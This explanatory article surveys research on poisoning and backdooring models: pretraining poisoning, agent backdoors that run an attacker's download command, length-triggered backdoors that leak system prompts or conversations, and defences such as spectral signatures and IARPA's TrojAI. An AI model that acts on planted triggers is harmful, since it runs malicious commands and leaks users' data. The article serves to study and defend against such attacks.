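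With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. A poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long on average, so for the largest model the poison rate was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{20\times 13\text{ billion}}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016=0.00016\%.$$

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The attack succeeded on both models, although the poisoned share differed by a factor of more than 20.

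Results differed between model sizes. Charts published by Anthropic show that with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. The charts also show that in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the backdoor began to work only after the model had been trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which may explain why 100 were too few.

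### Does the share matter at all?

The attack doesn't weaken as the clean data grows, even though the poison's weight in the average loss, *p*, shrinks. This is probably because more data also means more training steps. If training passes over the data once, each poisoned document contributes to one adjustment of the model's weights, however many clean documents there are. The clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the model's response to it.

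Dilution may also weaken the attack while larger models make up for it, because they need fewer examples to learn a pattern. In the main comparison, model size and clean data grew together, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The models trained on half and double the usual amount of text are better evidence about dilution because their size stayed the same. Their backdoors began to work after a similar number of poisoned documents, but the clean data varied only fourfold.

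Fine-tuning is cheap enough to test a much wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a downloadable chatbot model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset. To keep the same success rate on a larger dataset, an attacker has to keep 0.86^*β* × ln *n* constant. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, which between three and four extra poisoned examples cancel out, since 0.86^3.4 is about 3/5. According to this formula, the share of examples that are poisoned matters, but only slightly. The researchers caution that many other formulas would behave similarly over the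 range they tested.

The researchers found the same pattern with another target behaviour, switching from English to German, when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's own service. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the training setup. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. It also depends on how the poisoned examples are distributed among batches, the groups of examples that a training algorithm processes before each adjustment to the weights. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that it needs a certain number of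 separate adjustments.

An experiment with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, fits this explanation. Souly and colleagues took three published copies of the model, saved at different points in its pretraining, and continued training them on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. Four batches were enough to plant the German backdoor in each copy, although one copy had already been trained on four times as much clean data as another. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so this attack used about 4,000 poisoned examples, not 250.

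The study does not show that 250 documents are enough to backdoor any language model. Its largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the behaviours it targeted in pretraining were simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set, rather than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

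### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Souly and colleagues found that the further training a developer gives a pretrained model before release often weakens a backdoor. Further pretraining on clean data slowly reduced the success rate of the German backdoor in Pythia. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few results to say why. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

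They also imitated safety training by training the German-speaking models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more cut its success rate below 30%. For Pythia, the success rate fell almost to zero. The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack lasting from pretraining through to a realistic finished product.

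In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time without tampering with the model again.

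Some of the poisoned documents showed the behaviour in imitation chats. Others were ordinary-looking technical texts, such as notes on a software change, which stated that the trigger calls for this command. The technical texts worked better in most cases. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which might already exist on a victim's machine.

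The attack success rate on the finished 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.7% with the factual texts and the file-path trigger, but 10.5% with the rare string. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. The researchers argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, an average success rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and their general test scores matched those of clean models.

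This backdoor may have survived because nothing in the later training contradicted it. Souly and colleagues' German questions trained the model directly against the target behaviour, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean data taught the agent to use a command line but probably did nothing to correct what the agent had learned about the trigger.

The experiment also complicates the claim that model size doesn't matter, because for this more complicated behaviour, larger models were much easier to attack. All three models saw the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, but the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Because the total amount of text never changed, the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their share.

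Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts of poison. When they poisoned 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero. That is a much weaker result than Souly and colleagues got with 250 documents, which contained slightly less text and reliably made models produce gibberish. Each of Hu and colleagues' low-poison results also comes from a single training run.

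### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The figures for preference data look much higher than those for pretraining. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* attacks a two-step process, in which the poison has to influence the reward model before it can influence the chatbot. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. According to *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to make a model trained with DPO give harmful responses to the trigger, compared with 3% to 4% in an earlier analysis. An attacker who used a DPO-based score to choose which pairs to poison needed a fraction of the data that random selection required.

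| Study | Training data | Poison | Share | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion tokens of pretraining text | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Gibberish from the finished chatbot |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same amount | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | The finished chatbot repeats its prompt |
| Souly and colleagues | 260 billion tokens of pretraining text | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% | Gibberish straight after pretraining |
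| Hu and colleagues | 100 billion tokens of pretraining text | 100 million tokens | 0.1% | A malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts |
| *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* | Preference pairs | Depends on the size of the dataset | 0.5% | A harmful response |

Preference datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so the table does not show that preference data is thousands of times harder to poison. In a set of 100,000 pairs, 0.5% is 500 pairs, which is close to the number of poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Some target behaviours are also harder to implant than others, and a backdoor that has to survive further training is harder to achieve than one that researchers measure immediately.

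Even the two results for gibberish are closer than they appear when given as percentages. Zhang and colleagues tested only powers of ten, and found that the attack clearly worked with one million tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (420,000 tokens). The studies therefore agree on the number of tokens needed, but they may not agree on the number of documents, because Zhang and colleagues' imitation chats were much shorter and a million tokens would contain far more than 250 of them.

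### A backdoor triggered by length

In these experiments the trigger is something in the text, such as a keyword or a file path. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input instead. Current language models process tokens in parallel, so they need separate information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A model can learn to treat this positional information as a trigger, even if every word of the input is harmless.

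The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data with ordinary texts of a certain length, all given a label the attacker has picked. In the basic version, the model sorted news articles and other texts into categories, and the backdoor made it put texts of the right length into a single target category. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.43% of the time on average, and the rate came close to 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned. A clean model would also assign some texts to the target category, about 25% of them in one test on news articles.

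Unlike a rare keyword, a trigger based on length may well occur in clean training data, in texts with correct labels. Wen and colleagues added 100 such texts to see how much they weakened the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell to 78.12% when the trigger was an exact length, but was still 94.90% when the trigger was any length above a threshold. With this kind of trigger, the attacker therefore has to consider how many clean examples contradict the backdoor as well as how many poisoned ones support it.

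To check that the model was responding to position, the researchers took a model with a threshold of 90 tokens and gave it texts of 30 to 60 tokens. It put 24.2% of them in the target category, about the share that belonged there. The researchers then renumbered the tokens so that neighbours appeared to be two places apart, and the figure rose to 81.7%. At three places apart, it was 100%. Adding the same number to every position had no effect, so the model was using the distances between tokens.

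A more serious version made the model reveal its system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. Wen and colleagues trained the model with only ten system prompts, but it also revealed prompts it had not been trained on. The threshold was 64 tokens, and the model revealed the full prompt in every test with 67 or more.

A user can also activate such a backdoor by accident, simply by continuing the conversation. In another experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model output an instruction to email the conversation to the attacker. The model did this correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with 700 or more. The second figure comes from only 32 trials, and the researchers checked only the first 30 tokens of the copied conversation. They call the result a proof of concept because the attack sometimes failed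 even in the longest conversations. Its practical effect, they add, depends on the model and on how the application handles such instructions, among other things.

Finally, Wen and colleagues tested whether retraining on another task would remove the system-prompt backdoor. They planted it using a dataset of programming tasks, then fine-tuned the model on clean news articles. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model scored 91.55% on the news task, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

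## Finding the poisoned examples in a training set

A developer who trains a model on other people's data could remove a backdoor by deleting the poisoned examples and retraining. But they have to find the examples without knowing the trigger, the target behaviour or whether anyone has tampered with the data.

### Spectral signatures

The method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed starts by training a model on the suspect data, backdoor included. For each training image *x*ᵢ, the defender records its representation *R*(*x*ᵢ), the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers computes from the image. The defender then takes one label at a time, say "bird". They average the representations of all images with that label, subtract the average from each, and find the direction *v* in which the results vary most. Each image's score is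 its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch.

This works if the trigger dominates the variation within a class. Ordinary bird pictures differ in many small ways. Plane pictures with a trigger and the label "bird" all differ from real bird pictures in the same way, because the network has learned to rely on the trigger. This signal was too weak to detect in the raw pixels, but training made it strong enough.

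Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if their average representations are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here *ε* is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and *σ*² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. When the condition holds, less than a share *ε* of the clean images score above some cut-off, and less than a share *ε* of the poisoned images score below it. The rarer the poison, the further apart the groups' averages must be, from about 7.7*σ* at 10% poison to about 24.5*σ* at 1%. The method can succeed even when the condition fails, but a defender can't check the condition without already knowing which images are poisoned.

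The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In one attack they added 500 pictures of planes, each marked with a single grey pixel and labelled "bird". The trained model then classified 89.8% of planes with the pixel as birds. The method missed seven of the 500 poisoned pictures, and retraining cut the misclassification rate to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned pictures. With 250 poisoned pictures, the rate was 74.2% before retraining and 2.0% after, although the method missed 57 of them. The method found every poisoned picture in nine of the 16 runs in the paper's main results.

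The defender has to guess an upper limit for *ε*, and the method deletes 1.5 times that share of every class. A defender who allows for 5% poison therefore loses 7.5% of the data even if all of it is clean. In these experiments the deletions barely affected clean accuracy, which stayed between 92% and 93%.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also look inside a network trained on the suspect data. (This is Bryant Chen, not the Xinyun Chen of the sunglasses experiment.) They reason that the network assigns the same label to a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker for different reasons, and that the difference should be visible in its last hidden layer. The defender collects this layer's outputs for all images with one label, compresses each to ten numbers, and sorts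 them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm.

The algorithm always produces two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest test is to compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, with 70 to 30 the most lopsided case, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. The most reliable test also took the most computation. The defender leaves out one cluster, trains a new model on the rest of the data, and uses it to classify the omitted images. The new model's predictions mostly match the labels if the images are clean, but if they are poisoned, it mostly assigns them to the class they came from.

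On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". It assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned, and the size test requires a tighter limit, which the defender has to choose. The tests don't show how well the method works when poison is rare. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a working backdoor by poisoning 10% of the class or less, although other attacks need far less.

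Both methods fail when the poisoned images' representations resemble the clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 is subtle enough to keep clustering from separating the images well, though Tran and colleagues caught most such images with their own score. The attack by Saha and colleagues is even harder to detect because it gives correctly labelled pictures the internal representations of triggered ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures against this attack in which the defender knew the poisoned class and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones. The method found none for most pairs of classes and almost half in the best case.

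### Poison that the network learns too quickly

Models learn strong triggers easily, and Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) use this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* to find poisoned examples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the loss during training. For six of the nine, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean images fell slowly.

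Their method widens this gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, whenever an image's loss drops below 0.5, the training algorithm pushes it back up. The network learns poisoned images so fast that their loss tends to fall below the limit anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, the algorithm trains normally on the other 99% and in reverse on the 1%, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the label. This works even if the defender finds only a reasonably pure sample of the poisoned images.

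The method cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%. The worst result was 29.81%, for an attack that combines features of several classes. The method still worked reasonably well when half of the data was poisoned, but when 70% was poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded more than 60% of the time. Li and colleagues argue that nobody should train on a dataset that heavily poisoned.

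Attacks that poison very few images look like the bigger problem. The method assumes that the poison rate is well above the 1% set aside, yet the same paper notes that some attacks succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, so if only 50 were poisoned, at least 450 of those set aside would be clean, and the network would be unlearning mostly good data.

### Can anyone tell a trigger from a feature?

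All of these methods treat the poison as something foreign to the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that poison cannot be called foreign without further assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Yet a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", is a plausible training image, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag it.

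An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball". Other researchers found that adding antlers to other animals makes a model trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". These are natural trojans, and they act just like planted triggers. With either kind, the model has learned to associate a visible feature with a label, and the images may not show whether somebody put the feature there on purpose.

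The argument rests on examples, not on a formal impossibility proof, but I find no gap in it as far as it goes.

 

Classical statistics can detect outliers by assuming that clean data follows a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Every defence therefore relies on some other assumption, which an attacker who knows it can try to violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. Some clean-label attacks violate this last assumption.

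Khaddaj and colleagues choose the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure the strength of a feature *φ* by how much one more training example with that feature helps the model on other examples that have it:

$$s_\varphi(k)=g_\varphi(k+1)-g_\varphi(k)$$

Here *g*(*k*) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature when *k* others like them are in the training set. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, but one more picture with sky in it helps very little. An attacker would find it hard to get around the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature. If some natural feature were stronger, it would itself make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to single out the trigger.

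To estimate the strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and measured how including each training image affected the result on every other. They then looked for a group of images that strongly support one another. They prove that if the trigger is stronger than every other feature of the same size by enough, and the estimates are accurate enough, the best-scoring group is exactly the set of poisoned images. The proof relies on knowing the number of poisoned images, which a defender doesn't, and on an exact search, which is impractical. The researchers instead tried several group sizes with an approximate search and usually deleted the top-scoring 10% of the data, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the method they tested.

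The table gives results for four of their eight experiments, as the share of images with the trigger that the retrained model classified correctly.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, 1.5% poison | 19.90% | 19.68% | 30.99% | 85.06% |
| Changed labels, 5% poison | 12.92% | 12.93% | 13.63% | 83.13% |
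| Correct labels, 1.5% poison | 75.58% | 82.83% | 85.41% | 83.72% |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | 41.89% | 51.05% | 85.60% | 84.79% |

It is surprising that spectral signatures did poorly when the poisoned examples had changed labels, given Tran and colleagues' success with the method. Khaddaj and colleagues used different attacks and their own version of spectral signatures, which may explain part of the difference. An earlier method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model with clean data, did slightly better than Khaddaj and colleagues' own method in six of the eight experiments but clearly worse in one of the other two.

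The assumption also failed in one case, where 5% of the training images were poisoned and their labels changed. Half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the model the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data solved the problem. But the researchers could diagnose it because they knew which images were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

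### Why web text is harder to filter

These methods don't transfer easily to pretraining text. They mostly compare examples that share a label, and web pages have no labels. Most also require at least one full training run before the defender can delete anything, which is practical for CIFAR-10 but not for a leading language model.

Poisoned examples can also be extremely rare. The 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text for Souly and colleagues' largest model. If Tran and colleagues' condition applied to such data, the clean and poisoned groups would have to be nearly 2,000*σ* apart to guarantee separation.

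Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch almost all of the poison. They cut the poison for the rare-string trigger from 0.1% of the training data to 0.0005%, as a filter that caught 99.5% of it would. The agent still produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20.0%. (Each figure comes from one training run.) False alarms matter less, because a developer with hundreds of billions of tokens can spare some good text.

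A filter also has very little to detect in Hu and colleagues' technical texts and file-path trigger. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes filtering fine-tuning data by how each example would change the model's weights, lists earlier triggers that contain no odd words, such as a grammatical structure or a writing style.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to examine closely. Researchers have applied spectral signatures to models that work with program code, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that, without a defence, every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. A language model can also read the data and filter it, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested this as one of six defences. In the basic version, the model looks for suspicious themes in 1,000 samples and then removes examples that match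 them. In the "oracle" version, it gets a full description of the attack, including its target. The paper reports that poisoning can survive defences that work on the data.

Poisoned examples may be hard to find partly because no single example has to look suspicious. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

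So adding clean data created the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists links German to the number task, because the name and the task always occur together, and that adding clean lists shows the task doesn't call for German, so the model links German to the name instead. The same effect appeared in a digit classifier with 500 mislabelled images in its training data. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the trigger raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. A developer who vets each supplier's data by training a separate test model on it could therefore pass a batch that becomes harmful when mixed with the rest.

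### What hashes and records of origin can show

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies to a defender who has only the data. A record of where each example came from, known as its provenance, gives the defender information that the examples don't contain.

The simplest such record is a hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one. It helps against images swapped through expired domains, which *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists as "split-view" manipulation. If the dataset's creators published a hash of the original image, a swapped image won't match it, and the developer can discard the download. The check will also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing by the website.

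A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. It can't detect Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot, because it would match the poisoned version. Nor can it detect a page that was already malicious when the dataset's creators first collected it.

Fuller records would list who supplied each document, when, and what processing it went through. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. If a source turns out to be compromised, the developer can use the records to find everything that came from it and retrain without it. But most web text is anonymous, and a contributor with a good record can still submit poisoned documents.

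For data written by other models, the record would have to include the instructions those models received. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the German instruction distinguishes the poisoned lists from honest ones, but it appears nowhere in the lists. A supplier who wanted to plant the backdoor would leave the instruction out of the record.

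## What IARPA's TrojAI and DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes set out to do

IARPA created TrojAI for organisations that buy a model or download one from a public repository. These organisations usually have not seen the training data, so they cannot remove poisoned examples from it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has run two related programmes. GARD developed defences against attempts to deceive machine learning systems in general. SABER hires specialists to attack military AI systems and find out how much damage they can do.

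### Why TrojAI tested finished models

IARPA presented TrojAI to potential research teams on 26 February 2019, published its call for proposals that May, and started the programme in 2020. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists the four organisations that led the research: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton, and the research institute SRI International. Four others handled testing and evaluation, so the teams that wrote the detectors did not evaluate their own work. These were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory; Johns Hopkins APL; the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University; and Sandia National Laboratories.

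TrojAI at first covered only detection, which meant estimating the probability that a finished model contained a backdoor. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to mitigation, because it is often impractical to discard a large, expensive model whenever a detector flags it. The final report appeared in January 2026.

IARPA gives two reasons for not relying on clean training data. Developers increasingly use vast public datasets that nobody can realistically secure, and many start from someone else's published model. A test that needs only the finished model works in both cases. It also works for buyers, who often can't see how the vendor trained the model, as Reese and colleagues point out. However, such a test can't use any evidence in the training data.

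TrojAI's scope therefore mostly excluded the search for poisoned examples, as well as backdoors built into a model's architecture, for instance through a tampered layer. The test team reasoned that a buyer could compare the architecture with well-known published designs and ask the vendor to justify any difference. That is a fair argument for standard designs, but a vendor's own design has no published original to compare it with.

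IARPA wanted outsiders to take part, so NIST put the datasets and a table of results online, and teams without an IARPA contract could also submit detectors. Reese and colleagues admit they had hoped for more engagement from other researchers.

### A test round from start to finish

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task, models and table of results. The first, in June 2020, covered image classification.

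In each round, the test team first trained many models and planted backdoors in some of them. Both the model and its backdoor had to work well. In an August 2023 round on answering questions about a text, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on ordinary questions, and above 0.75 for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. In the first round on large language models, in April 2024, every trigger in a model had to work more than 95% of the time, and the model had to score above 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

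The test team left 28,235 models out of the rounds, more than it used, because they failed such criteria or were surplus. Because of the criteria, the official scores apply to backdoors that work reliably, though an attacker who needs only an occasional success might settle for a weaker one.

Where it could, the team trained each model from scratch, starting from different random weights, so that even two clean models had very different weights. This was too expensive for large language models, so the team made all of those by fine-tuning published ones. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a detector can subtract the published weights from the suspect ones and examine the difference, which the team considered a much easier problem.

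The evaluators then divided the models into three groups. They released the training group to everyone, so that researchers could develop detectors on models they knew to be clean or backdoored. NIST kept the test group on its own machines and used it for the official scores. It also hid a holdout group to check those scores. In the first round, the training group contained 1,000 models and the other two contained 100 each.

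A research team packaged its detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded it to Google Drive because NIST's rules allowed no incoming connections to the test system. About every ten minutes, the system checked for new files. It copied each one to a virtual machine (a simulated computer, sealed off from the others) with its own graphics processor, disconnected the machine from the network, and ran the detector on the hidden models. The detector returned a probability that each model had a backdoor. The system then calculated and published the scores and sent the logs only to that team, which could try again after roughly 12 hours.

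NIST ran the teams' software on the hidden models itself instead of sending the models to the teams. Reese and colleagues chose this approach because people might otherwise have examined the models by hand, and the programme's goal was software that works without human help. Access to the models would also have revealed how their triggers behaved. Researchers usually watch their code as it runs, but now it had to run unattended on someone else's computer. NIST set up two small test machines so that teams could quickly find out whether their container started.

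Hiding the models doesn't entirely prevent overfitting, which here means tuning a detector to one set of models until it works poorly on others. A team that submits a new version every day can keep the changes that raise its score, even if they don't make the detector better in general. The holdout group was meant to catch this, since a detector that did much worse on the holdout models than on the test models probably had an inflated test score. NIST originally ran this check as part of each round and later only on demand. None of the three language-model datasets had a holdout group.

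For the official results, a detector also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of models, so that it would remain useful after the round ended.

In mitigation rounds, the container received a model, sometimes with a few example inputs, and returned a repaired version. It did not have to report whether the model had a backdoor. NIST then ran the repaired model on withheld clean and triggered inputs. A team could also supply a filter to examine or alter inputs before they reached the model.

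### How the programme scored detectors and repairs

The first official measure for detectors was cross-entropy. If a detector assigns a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, the detector's loss is −ln *p* when the model has one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The score is the average loss, and lower is better.

Cross-entropy loss turned out to be a poor fit, because many early detectors distinguished backdoored models from clean ones but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a detector gives every backdoored model a probability of 0.55 and every clean one 0.45. It separates the two perfectly, but its average loss is 0.60, hardly better than the 0.69 from assigning 0.5 to every model. The measure also treats similar mistakes very differently. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 produces a loss of 2.3, while giving it a probability of 1 produces an infinite loss. Teams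 spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to keep them away from 0 and 1.

The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. With scores *s* for *m* backdoored models and *t* for *n* clean ones, it is

$$\text{ROC-AUC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>t_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=t_j]\Big)$$

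where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Only the order of the scores matters, so the detector in the example gets a perfect 1. (The report is not quite consistent here. Its chapter on testing calls ROC-AUC the primary measure after the switch, while its conclusions describe a focus on both measures.)

ROC-AUC is fairer to the researchers but less informative for a user. Someone with a single model to check has nothing to rank it against, and needs a cut-off score above which to reject it. A ROC-AUC of 0.9 means that, given one clean model and one backdoored model, the detector ranks the clean one as more suspicious about one time in ten. It doesn't measure how many clean models the user would reject at a cut-off that catches most backdoors.

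For mitigation, the test team devised a measure called fidelity. It multiplies the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that the repair removed by the share of the model's accuracy that survived:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Weighting the two factors equally is debatable. A repair that halves the attack success rate without affecting accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that eliminates the backdoor but halves the accuracy. An attacker who can try the trigger several times will probably still succeed against the first repaired model.

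For language models, the team used the MMLU score in place of accuracy. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses still scores about 25%. If a repair removed the backdoor completely but reduced a model from 60% to guessing, its fidelity would be about 0.42, which looks reasonable even though the model has lost all its knowledge. This is a reason to read the separate figures, which NIST also published.

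Fidelity does not apply to models that were clean before repair, because they have no attack to reduce. NIST's results listed the accuracy of these models separately, since a user who repairs every model as a precaution will damage some clean ones.

### The 27 datasets

Over the whole programme, the test team used 19,264 models in 27 datasets, and about half of the models had backdoors. The table groups the datasets by field. "Hidden" combines the test and holdout models.

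| Field | Datasets | Tasks | Released models | Hidden models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | Mostly recognising traffic signs and similar objects; one dataset for mitigation | 4,694 | 2,096 | 6,790 |
| Smaller language-processing models | 6 | Judging sentiment, finding names, answering questions, summarising | 2,346 | 4,536 | 6,882 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | Including PDF files, Android apps, Windows programs and network traffic | 852 | 1,716 | 2,568 |
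| Reinforcement learning | 4 | LavaWorld and other simulated environments | 588 | 1,324 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | Drawing and labelling boxes around objects | 265 | 653 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | Detection in two datasets, mitigation in one | 25 | 169 | 194 |
| **Total** | **27** | | **8,770** | **10,494** | **19,264** |

Large language models make up 1% of the total. TrojAI couldn't work on them until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, about three years into the programme. They were also expensive to make and store. The 360 PDF classifiers together take up 61 megabytes, while the 24 models in the first language-model dataset take up 305 gigabytes. The largest had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

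The two detection datasets for language models contained 24 and 147 models. NIST released 12 models from the smaller one and hid the other 12, which is very few for measuring a detector. If six of the hidden models had backdoors, there were only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model to rank, and each misranked pair lowered the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03. A random ranking would get a perfect score once in 924 attempts, so a perfect score is good evidence that a detector does something useful, but much weaker evidence that it would still be perfect on a thousand models.

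The test team also found that the backdoors in the smaller dataset were very easy to detect, because the models had learned the fixed trigger phrases they were trained on as well as how to respond to them. Given only the word "mercury", one model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", which a normal model would have little reason to do. For the later round, the team replaced the set responses with the made-up advertisements.

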